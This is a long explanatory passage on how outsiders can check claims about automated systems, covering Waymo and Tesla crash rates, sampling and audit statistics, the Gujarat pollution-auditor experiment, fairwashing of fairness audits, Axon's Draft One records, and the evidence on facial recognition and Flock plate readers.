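Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the human rate is 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates amount to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers.

An outsider can redo most of this analysis. Waymo provides files with its miles in each city, the federal report number of every crash it counted, and the human crashes and miles by small area. For example, removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers the human rate to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The claim about serious injuries is more sensitive to small changes because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, and three more serious cases would lower the reduction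 from 95% to 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with all the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and found 159 that were at least possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

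The two studies can be compared on injury crashes:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco, 2021–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

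The overall reductions are nearly the same, but the underlying rates differ. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues excluded minor complaints and did not adjust the human rate. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's human rate is five times theirs. Waymo's adjustment explains about 40% of that difference. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because their human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the busy districts where its cars drive.

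Even the least favorable combination of the two, Waymo's own crash rate against the IIHS's human rate, gives Waymo 47% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts all of Waymo's minor injuries but only the minor injuries in human-driven crashes that were reported to police.

Nobody outside Waymo can check its mileage, but outsiders can calculate how wrong it would have to be to erase the benefit. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have Waymo's 64 crashes in about 16 million miles. Waymo would have had to overstate its 50 million miles more than threefold for its cars to be no better than human drivers, which seems very unlikely. The IIHS has some connection to Waymo, since researchers from both helped write a checklist for studies of this kind. But it used its own method, and it published a result for Austin,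 based on only two crashes, in which Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

These studies show that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the same areas. That average includes drunk and distracted people, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver might be smaller. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes fell by a similar amount. If driverless taxis add traffic, some of the benefit to the public would disappear even if the crash rate per mile stayed low.

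### Why Tesla's figures are harder to check

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but needs a driver who is ready to take over. The company has promoted it as ten times safer than human drivers, and American senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Because a person is supervising, the figure measures the driver and the software together. That reflects how customers use the product, but it is not evidence of how safely the car would drive alone, since the driver may prevent some crashes and may switch the system off in difficult conditions.

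A fair human benchmark would also need the same mix of roads as the system being tested, because highway driving is simpler. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, but 58% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were on highways, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter very critical of Tesla. The newsletter also reports that crashes with airbag deployments rose steeply in 2026, but that count can rise just because more people use the system.

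Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla decides which incidents are notable. Even if the phrase means that nobody was hurt, the distance is too short to show much. At the IIHS's human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about 0.6 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and more than half the time they would have none.

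The federal reports could fill some of the gap, but companies can black out parts of them. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla removed the explanations from its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every description they read, and some companies had removed the whole text. The reporting rules can also change. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor damage, so a fall in a company's total after that date may not mean its cars are crashing less.

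When a company publishes no usable mileage, an outsider can still compare the types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of driverless crashes at every company that files federal reports with the mix among human drivers. A low share of crashes at junctions, for example, suggests that the cars handle junctions relatively well. But this method can't show how often the cars crash, and the share might be low because the company has many crashes of another kind. The IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company report its miles each month by location, with separate figures for miles driven with and without human supervision.

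## Checking whether the records supplied are complete and sound

The records a deployer supplies can be incomplete or wrong even when nobody meant to mislead, so a checker should test them before calculating anything from them. Much of this testing is simple comparison, but some requires judging cases again by hand.

### Comparing totals with somebody else's records

The most useful check is to compare the records supplied with figures that another body or department recorded for its own purposes. Courts list the people who appear before them, dispatch centres log the officers they send out, and finance departments record every payment. Chicago's inspector general used dispatch records to match gunshot alerts to what police found. The Metropolitan Police's log agreed with its claim of one arrest every 35 minutes in Croydon, but the force wrote both, so this showed only that the force was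 consistent. Court records would test the claim independently.

Suppose the invented council that flags housing payments answers the model request with a spreadsheet covering 18 months. It lists 8,500 flagged payments, of which staff found 1,700 to be wrong, and gives the money stopped or recovered as £510,000. The council's payment ledger, however, shows only £390,000 in cancelled payments and repayments. The other £120,000 could have several innocent explanations, each of which can be checked in the records. If tenants are still repaying, the accounts will list them as debtors. If staff counted a payment twice, its reference number will appear twice. If the council included future payments that it assumes it prevented, no ledger entry will match them, and that part of the figure is an estimate.

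The checker should follow each claimed success to the ledger or the court file to find any that the deployer invented or counted twice. They should also start from the ledger or the court list and look for each case in the deployer's records to find any the deployer left out.

### Missing months, sites and failures

The council's software flags 500 payments a month, so 18 months should produce about 9,000, but the spreadsheet is 500 short. A count for each month will show whether one month is missing or every month is slightly low. If the system numbers its alerts in order, the first and last numbers also show how many rows there should be.

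A gap in the records doesn't always make the result unusable. Of the 8,500 payments on the list, 20% were wrong. If none of the missing 500 were wrong, the precision over the whole period would be 19%, and if all of them were, it would be 24%. The checker can publish that range and continue. If half the rows were missing, the range would be too wide to be useful.

The checker can find missing sites by comparing the records with the contract or the vendor's invoices, which usually list where the system runs. Missing failures are harder to spot, because a file that contains only successes can look complete. The checker should ask how the deployer records an alert that led nowhere and look for such rows. If that category is always empty, staff probably don't use it.

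Definitions can also change partway through the records, as they did when the UK's benefits department changed the assumptions behind its savings figures. Suppose that from January 2026 the council's precision jumps from 20% to 35%, while the average error falls from £300 to £170. The council would find 175 errors a month instead of 100 but still recover about £30,000. The most likely explanation is that staff had started counting small paperwork mistakes as wrong payments. Dated copies of the staff guidance would show whether they had. The checker should calculate results for the two periods separately until those copies are available.

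### Judging a random sample again

Totals can agree even when the verdicts behind them are wrong. To find out how often staff were right to record an alert as correct, someone has to re-examine the cases.

Suppose a deployer says that 90% of its 5,000 alerts were correct. The checker picks 200 at random, judges each one again and finds 150 correct, so the estimate is 75%. Another 200 would have given a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs a margin of error. For a share p in a sample of n cases, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of 69% to 81%. About 19 in 20 samples will give a range that includes the true figure.

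The true share of correct alerts is therefore probably between 69% and 81%, so the claim fails. The deployer claimed 4,500 correct alerts but probably had between 3,450 and 4,050. If the claim were true, the checker's sample would contain about 180 correct alerts on average, and 150 or fewer only about once in a billion samples.

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of alerts, so 200 cases would give nearly the same margin for half a million alerts. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If the checker had looked at only 20 alerts and found 15 correct, the margin would have been 19 points, too wide to rule out that 90% of all alerts were correct.

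The people who judge the cases should not see the deployer's verdict or the system's score, because someone who reads "confirmed" at the top of a file will tend to look for reasons to agree. It also helps to mix in some cases that the system did not flag, so that the judges can't assume every file is an alert. Having two people judge each case separately helps too. If the two often disagree, "correct" has no clear meaning, and the deployer's 90% is as doubtful as the checker's 75%.

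Some files will not contain enough evidence to judge whether an alert was correct. If 25 of the 50 alerts that the checker did not count as correct were of this kind, counting them all as correct would raise the estimate to 87.5%, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. That result would be consistent with the claim. A checker should therefore publish the number of unclear cases and calculate the result twice, counting them first as incorrect and then as correct.

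### When the sample contains no errors

When a deployer reports that a checker found nothing wrong in 200 cases, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n cases in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small error rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

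If the council's checker looks at 200 payments that the software did not flag and finds none wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The council makes about 9,500 such payments a month, so the software could still be missing up to about 140 errors a month, more than the 100 it catches. To support a claim that fewer than 0.5% of alerts are wrong, a checker would need to look at 600 alerts and find none wrong.

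### Why the checker must draw the sample

This arithmetic assumes that every case had the same chance of being in the sample. In the example of 5,000 alerts, about 3,750 were correct, so a deployer that picked the 200 cases itself could easily supply only correct ones. It could also mislead the checker by accident, because staff who are short of time will send the files that are easy to find, and these are likely to be closed cases with complete paperwork and a clear result.

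The checker should first get a list of every alert, with reference numbers and dates, and keep a copy. The checker should only then choose cases using random numbers and ask for those files, with a short deadline so that nobody has time to tidy them. Files that the deployer can't find must stay in the sample as missing, because replacing them would leave a sample of cases that were easy to find.

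### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who controls a check. Since 1996 the state has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who took pollution readings and reported them to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but nobody involved trusted the results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

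Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a common fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

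Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two.

| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned at random and paid from a common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for smoke particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
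| Colleges' readings for smoke particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for smoke particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. The cluster of readings just inside the limit was itself a warning sign. A checker can look for the same pattern in a deployer's data, such as a force's average response time beating its target by a few seconds every month. A cluster isn't proof, since factories might have been aiming for the limit, but the repeated readings ruled that out.

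Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because the worst polluters, who faced the heaviest penalties, had cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

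The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The results also come from one state over two years, and assessing a fraud alert takes more judgement than measuring emissions from a chimney. Even so, a welfare agency that hires a consultant to confirm its savings, or an employer that pays for its own bias audit under New York City's law, is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory. A city council or an audit office can change this by choosing and paying the checker, and by having a second team repeat some of the work.

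### How a company can mislead a test of its system

Outsiders can test the system directly instead of relying on records that may be doctored, but a company can behave differently when it knows that a test is under way. Computer scientists have studied this problem, which they call fairwashing, since 2019, mostly in tests of whether a system treats groups of people fairly.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, a 2025 paper, surveys some of the ways a company can make its system look fairer than it is. It cites 2019 work on how a company can do this by offering a simplified explanation of the system's decisions. It also cites a 2020 study of companies that publish a set of decisions as proof of fairness, which can mislead because the company chooses which decisions to include.

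A company can also mislead an auditor by answering its questions with a different model from the one customers use. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women in real use, and the law requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. The company gives the auditor a special connection to the tool and changes enough answers on that connection to select 32% of women, which meets the requirement. The auditor could send a million test applications and would still measure 32%. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves more generally that an auditor who has only the company's connection can't detect manipulation if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold.

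An auditor can check for manipulation by using a second source of answers that the company doesn't control. For example, the auditor could collect the decisions that real applicants received through the ordinary website and submit the same applications through the audit connection. The more often the two sets of decisions differ for women, the stronger the evidence of manipulation. A few differences prove little, because applicants may misremember what they entered and the company may have updated its tool in between. Auditors can avoid the audit connection altogether by using the product as the public does, as the testers of election chatbots tried to do.

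An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is also harder to fool, because a company that alters its answers to pass one test is likely to get other things wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* formalizes this idea mathematically, but describes audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. Work on the problem continues in *Fairness Auditing* (2026), which deals with lower bounds on manipulation, meaning the least that a company must have changed.

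This research doesn't show how often companies do any of this, but the same methods would work for benefit claims. For example, a vendor could choose which alerts to publish as evidence of its system's precision.

### Records that nobody kept

Checking the data cannot recover anything that the system discarded. Axon sells American police forces a tool called Draft One, which uses a version of ChatGPT to draft reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, sign a statement that it is accurate and paste it into the force's records.

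The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital rights group, obtained records from dozens of police agencies and found that Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, did not save its drafts, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the drafts, nobody can tell how many mistakes the software made, how many of them officers caught, or whether officers read the drafts. Claims that the tool writes accurate reports therefore can't be tested. Claims that it saves time lack some of the evidence needed to check them, because the time spent on corrections depends on how much there was to correct.

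Some police forces could not identify which reports the tool had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a line at the bottom of each report disclosing the use of AI, so its staff searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had trouble finding theirs, Axon first told them that there was no filter for such reports, then exported the data from its internal tracking. A checker told by a police force that no list exists should therefore ask whether the vendor has one.

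Axon replied to EFF's findings in a statement to the news site Ars Technica, published in full in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025). The company said that police have always kept only the final report and that officers remain responsible for what it contains. It also said that an audit trail that nobody can alter records every use of Draft One, and that agencies had recently gained the ability to export figures on each officer's use. Those figures answer part of the criticism because they show who used the tool and how often, but they don't show what it wrote. The comparison with ordinary reports is also weak because, as EFF pointed out, a Draft One report has two authors, while an officer's own early drafts have only one.

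California law has since changed. From 1 January 2026, police there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also record who used the AI and which recordings it drew on, according to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder. Utah requires a disclaimer on such reports but, by EFF's account, does not require police to keep the draft. Elsewhere the rules are still unsettled. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (November 2026) reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their written accounts.

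Axon's *Draft One User Guide* also describes a new setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. It is available only in the United States and is off by default. The software still does not save versions between that draft and the final report. A checker should first ask the agency when it turned the setting on, because drafts from before then are gone, and then request a random sample of drafts with their final reports.

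Even these pairs can mislead, because the guide describes another setting that stops officers from submitting a report until they have changed a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. If a force uses it, officers will make some edits only to meet the minimum, and a checker who counted every edit as a correction would make the software look worse than it is. Axon's software also helps write reports that mention its Tasers and body cameras, so those reports are not a fully independent source for checking claims about these products.

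### Fixing records in advance with a hash

Even when records exist, a checker may worry that someone has changed them since. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, offers an easy way to find out. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches. Nobody can learn anything useful about the file's contents from the string, provided the contents are too long or varied to guess.

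A police force could calculate the hash of its alert log at the end of every month and publish it somewhere the force can't alter, such as a newspaper or a regulator's website. An auditor who receives the log two years later can calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the log hasn't changed since the force published the first one.

This also helps with sampling. The deployer publishes the hash of its complete list of alerts, and the checker then uses the next national lottery result as the starting point for the random numbers that select the sample. This prevents the deployer from editing the list to suit the sample and protects the checker from accusations of choosing the worst cases.

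A matching hash does not show that the log was true or complete on the day the deployer hashed it. If an officer records a false alert as correct before the log is hashed at the end of the month, the hash will still match. A dishonest deployer could also prepare two logs, publish both hashes and later produce whichever log looks better, so the deployer must publish only one hash for each period, on a fixed date. Harmless changes, such as saving the file in another format or deleting one person's record as the law may require, also change the hash. Hashing each record separately solves the deletion problem, but short records then need random characters added so that nobody can guess their contents from the hashes.

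### Analysing records in a secure environment

A deployer may refuse to release case files because they contain personal data, which is often a good reason. The two sides can then agree to let the checker work inside a secure environment, a locked-down computer system that holds the full records. The checker can run calculations there but can't copy the records out, and staff inspect each table for anything that could identify a person before releasing it. Researchers who obtain internal data from large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act must keep it secure, and could work this way.

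A secure environment protects the people in the records, but it doesn't make the records complete. If the deployer loads the data, it decides what to include, so the checker still needs to reconcile the totals against court or payment records and must get permission in advance to bring those in. If the deployer has published a hash of the data file, the checker can also confirm that the file in the environment is the one that was hashed.

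Inspecting results before publication can hide failures. Staff often block small counts because a count of three people might identify them, and error counts are often the smallest in the table. A rule against publishing counts below ten would have blocked the nine wrong alerts in Western Australia's facial recognition trial. The agreement should limit the inspection to privacy and let someone other than the deployer decide, because the deployer could use privacy as a reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

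Readers can't repeat an analysis run inside a locked system. But the checker can publish the program that produced the figures, and a second team with access to the same system can run it again.

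## Working out what the system itself changed

When the Metropolitan Police published the results of its live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, it announced that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on live facial recognition, cited the fall when she called the technology a powerful tool. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the fall the cameras caused. Attribution means deciding how much of a result is due to the system and how much to staff, other tools or chance. Here it requires estimating how much crime Croydon would have had that winter without the cameras.

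### Other reasons crime might have fallen

Crime may have been falling more widely. A drop in shoplifting across London would have lowered the Croydon figure with or without the cameras, and the force gave no figure for anywhere else in its announcement.

The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so crime there might have fallen even without the pilot. Crime in any small area rises and falls from year to year, and police tend to step in after a bad spell. If an area usually has about 2,000 crimes every six months but had 2,200 just before the police arrived, a return to normal will be a 9% fall even if the police do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Five years of figures for the same streets would show whether the winter before the pilot was unusually bad.

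Extra officers could also explain some of the fall. The cameras ran only when officers were there to respond, and a shopping street full of police can deter thieves without cameras. The cameras ran for roughly 101 of the pilot's nearly 4,400 hours, so they were off about 98% of the time. Most of a 10.5% fall would therefore have had to come while they were off. That could have happened because persistent offenders were in custody or because people had heard about the cameras and stayed away.

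A thief who avoids the cameras may steal somewhere else, which criminologists call displacement. The Met did not define "the area" in its announcement. If it means the streets around the two camera sites, crime could have fallen there and risen a mile away.

The comparison with the previous year could also make the cameras look less effective than they are, because the earlier winter was probably not free of facial recognition. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) dates the first trials in the borough to about three years earlier, and police had been making arrests there with camera vans since at least the start of 2024. The 10.5% could therefore at most measure the difference between cameras on lampposts and occasional visits by a van.

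The force also reported a 21% fall in violence against women and girls, the biggest fall of any type of crime. When a force compares many types of crime, one will always have the biggest fall, and chance alone can make that fall large.

### Comparing Croydon with somewhere else

An outsider can account for a wider fall in crime by subtracting the change in a similar area without the cameras, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose crime there fell by 7% over the same period. Subtracting that from the 10.5% fall in the area with the cameras leaves 3.5 percentage points that the wider trend does not explain.

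The method assumes that, without the cameras, crime in Croydon would have fallen by the same 7%. Nobody can prove this, but an outsider can check whether crime in the two areas rose and fell together in the years before the pilot. If crime did not follow a similar pattern in both, the other area is a poor comparison. The comparison also fails if the cameras affected the other area. If thieves moved there from Croydon, they would raise its crime and make the cameras look more effective than they were. If the Met's camera vans had visited it, they might have lowered its crime and hidden some of the benefit.

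The 3.5 points would also include the effect of everything else that changed only in Croydon, including the extra officers. The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose that each area had 2,000 crimes in the earlier winter, so that Croydon fell to 1,790 and the comparison area to 1,860. Croydon then had 70 fewer crimes than the 1,860 expected, a difference of 3.8%. If crimes happen independently of one another, the standard error of that result (on a logarithmic scale) is √(1/2000 + 1/1790 + 1/2000 + 1/1860), or about 0.046. The 95% range runs from a 12% fall to a 5% rise. The areas would need about five times as many crimes for an effect of this size to be distinguishable from zero.

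San Francisco is a real example with much larger changes. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, reported in *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) that theft from vehicles fell by 78% in the city between 2022 and 2025, compared with 37% across California. The difference is 41 percentage points. But if the city had followed the state, 63 of every 100 thefts would have remained. Only 22 did, which is 65% fewer than expected. Both calculations are legitimate, and when falls are this large, a checker should report which one they used.

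A simple comparison of crime before and after San Francisco installed its Flock Safety plate readers would credit them with a fall that had started before they arrived. GrowSF attributes the sharp fall to a police operation against organised thieves, because it began when the city launched that operation in September 2023. The city later bought 400 plate readers, and when only the first 100 were up, property crime was already 33% lower than a year before, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco’s New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*. The mayor said only that arrests made with the cameras were helping to sustain the reductions.

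### Planning the comparison in advance

A comparison is more convincing if somebody plans it before the system starts. The main designs need different things from the deployer:

| Design | What stands in for the counterfactual | What an outsider needs from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Places that lost the draw | Consent before the start, the full list of places, and a log of where staff really used the system |
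| Staggered introduction | Places that are still waiting | The date each place started, and how the deployer decided the order |
| Matched comparison areas | Similar places without the system | Exact boundaries and dates, and whatever else staff did there at the time |

Crime figures are often public, so an outsider who knows the dates can sometimes do the last two without the deployer's help. A randomised trial needs the deployer to let chance decide where the system goes.

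Researchers have run such trials on plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly assigned 15 of 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring jurisdictions to patrols with readers and found no detectable effect on car theft. In one trial described by CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, supervisors gave each officer a daily envelope with five randomly chosen hot spots so that officers could not pick the places themselves. CrimeSolutions rates the older patrol readers "Ineffective". Those trials were small and tested readers that were on a street for only part of a shift, so they provide little evidence about fixed cameras that monitor a road all day.

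A trial can also separate the effect of a device from that of the officers who carry it by sending the same patrols out with and without it. *Do license plate readers enhance initial and residual deterrent* describes a study of this kind, with 785 patrols at 33 hot spots over four and a half months. A similar trial in Croydon would send officers to the High Street on randomly chosen days and use the cameras on only half of those days. It would show what the cameras added to the patrols, though effects that carried over from one day to the next would blur the result.

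An earlier experiment, published by Christopher Koper, Bruce Taylor and Daniel Woods in 2013, compared patrols using license plate readers with patrols checking plates by hand. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, reports that drug crime fell in the reader areas in the weeks after the patrols but rose by a corresponding amount on the routes with manual checks. This suggests that the crime moved from one to the other. Car theft fell only in the areas without readers.

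Staggered introduction suits large projects because they usually reach one place at a time. Antonelli and Beck (2020), in *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City*, studied a reform that New York's police began in two of the city's 76 precincts in May 2015 and completed in October 2018. Precincts that had not yet started could be used to estimate what would have happened without the reform in those that had. This comparison is no longer possible once every precinct has joined, and it can mislead if the police start with the most troubled precincts. A deployer can easily avoid the second problem by choosing the order at random. The Met had an opportunity to do this when it planned to extend its lamppost cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, as reported in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

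Comparing matched areas is the simplest approach and also the easiest to get wrong. Wheeler (2016), in *A quasi-experimental evaluation using roadblocks and automatic license plate readers*, studied roadblocks where police in Buffalo, New York, used plate readers, and found that the result depended on the statistical model. According to the Reason Foundation, a simple comparison suggested that violent crime had fallen, while one that adjusted for the seasons suggested it had risen. The roadblocks were brief and many of the streets had little crime to begin with, so small changes in method could reverse the result.

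Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, installed nearly 100 fixed licence plate readers. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied how often and how quickly detectives closed cases of car theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery. Results improved in the areas with the most readers, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance after the researchers accounted for differences between the cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, a 2025 evaluation found that shootings and car thefts fell after a camera network expanded, but the city had started another crime programme in the same month.

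### How Flock Safety reached 10% of reported crime

Flock Safety's claim that it helps solve a tenth of reported American crime came from a January 2024 white paper. *Flock Exploiting the Use of Academics in Study, Reports 404 Media*, an article by IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, reports that two Flock employees wrote the paper and acknowledged the "consultation" of two academics, Johnny Nhan and Richard Helfers.

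Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?* explains the method. The company surveyed its customers between April and June 2023 and got usable answers from 123 agencies. It combined these with FBI data on how many crimes each agency cleared, and used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The company reported that one more camera per police officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. It then applied its framework to all its customers and estimated more than 700,000 crimes solved each year.

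Regression can control only for factors in the data. A department that can afford more cameras per officer may also have more detectives per case, and the regression would then attribute the effect of the extra detectives to the cameras. Applying the result to every customer also assumes that the 123 agencies resembled the rest of the more than 5,000 communities the company served.

Nhan's complaint that police records were too varied and incomplete for statistical analysis undermines the data as well as the method. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…*, a hostile article that quotes the 404 Media investigation at length, adds that he and Helfers joined the study late and that he was concerned about how Flock had framed the research. Flock had told him the data was a "starting point".

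The investigation also obtained emails about a later paper the two academics were planning. Flock had recommended police departments for them to study, and Nhan told one department that he would like to see a "big swing" between the figures before and after it adopted the cameras. Choosing departments because their figures changed a lot would make the cameras appear to have a large effect even if they did nothing. This problem is worst in small towns, where a fall from ten car thefts to five is a 50% drop but could easily be chance. The emails show how a vendor can influence the choice of sites even when academics do the research, but they are not evidence about the 10% figure.

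The company's newer numbers don't support the older claim. In its 2025 Impact Census, published in May 2026, Flock Safety estimated that its customers' jurisdictions have more than 40% of the country's crime. It counts 20% of cleared cases there as assisted. Even if police in those jurisdictions cleared half of reported crimes, which would be more than usual, the assisted cases would be about 4% of reported crime in the United States (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20). The real share is probably lower, although the company had gained customers since 2023. *We Can (and Do) Solve Crime*, a 2026 article from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, still repeats the old figure of 700,000.

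### What "assisted" can mean

The census asked agencies about crimes they solved directly with Flock's help, but the company presents the answers as cases that "involved" its technology. A plate reader could alert officers to a stolen car and lead them to arrest a driver nobody was looking for. Detectives who already had a suspect's name from a witness could also search for his plate to confirm that he was nearby, which may help in court but did not identify him. An agency might count both cases as assisted, and some might also count a search that found nothing.

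Suppose a police force clears 1,000 cases a year, 200 of them with help from plate-reading cameras. If detectives would have solved 150 of those 200 without the cameras, the cameras added 50, and the force solved about 5% more cases than it otherwise would have. The cameras may also have saved time on the other 150, but showing that would take different evidence. To estimate the 50, an outsider could take a random sample of assisted cases, remove the plate search from each file, and ask experienced detectives whether the remaining leads would have been enough to solve the case.

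Flock's figures for stolen vehicles suggest the gap can be wide. In the census, 42% of agencies said Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Yet the criminologists Mourtgos and Adams studied 216 agencies with Flock cameras and found that the cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen vehicles overall. They wrote in City Journal that most recovered vehicles are found by their owners, or turn up abandoned or crashed. Both findings can be true if the cameras often photograph stolen cars that somebody would have found anyway.

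### Did the cameras cut vehicle theft by 11%?

Mourtgos and Adams's working paper, *Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance* (2026), is the strongest evidence so far on fixed plate readers. It covers 216 agencies that switched on their first Flock cameras at different times between 2017 and 2023, and compares each one with agencies in the same population range that never adopted the cameras or had not yet done so. The sample includes 3,108 agencies that never adopted them, about 1,800 of which seem to have been close enough in size to serve as controls.

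Matthew West's *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026) goes through the paper's tables in detail. West works for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers, but most of his criticisms rest on the paper's own numbers and warnings.

| Outcome in the first year | Estimated change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | 11% lower | Already falling, relative to other agencies, in the four months before the cameras |
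| Ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crime | 5.2% lower | Trends were similar beforehand |
| Arrest rate for vehicle theft | 15.9% higher | Already rising in the three months before |
| Median time to recovery, for vehicles that police recovered | 0.28 days shorter | No improvement across all stolen vehicles |

All these changes are relative to the comparison agencies. Car theft surged nationally after 2019, so an 11% relative fall could mean that thefts rose 16% in a city with cameras and 30% elsewhere. The headline of Flock Safety's summary, that vehicle thefts "fell 11%", doesn't make this clear.

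Cameras cannot prevent thefts before anyone installs them, so the early fall needs another explanation. Mourtgos and Adams suggest that the early rise in arrests could reflect preparatory work, wrong dates, pilot cameras or a wider push against car theft that included buying cameras. The cameras could still be responsible if the dates were wrong or there were pilot cameras, but a wider push would account for some of the effect. Flock could help settle this by releasing the installation date of every camera, including pilots. Researchers could then also test whether the effect grew as agencies added cameras, as it generally should if cameras caused it. The typical agency had six cameras in the first month and 23 after a year.

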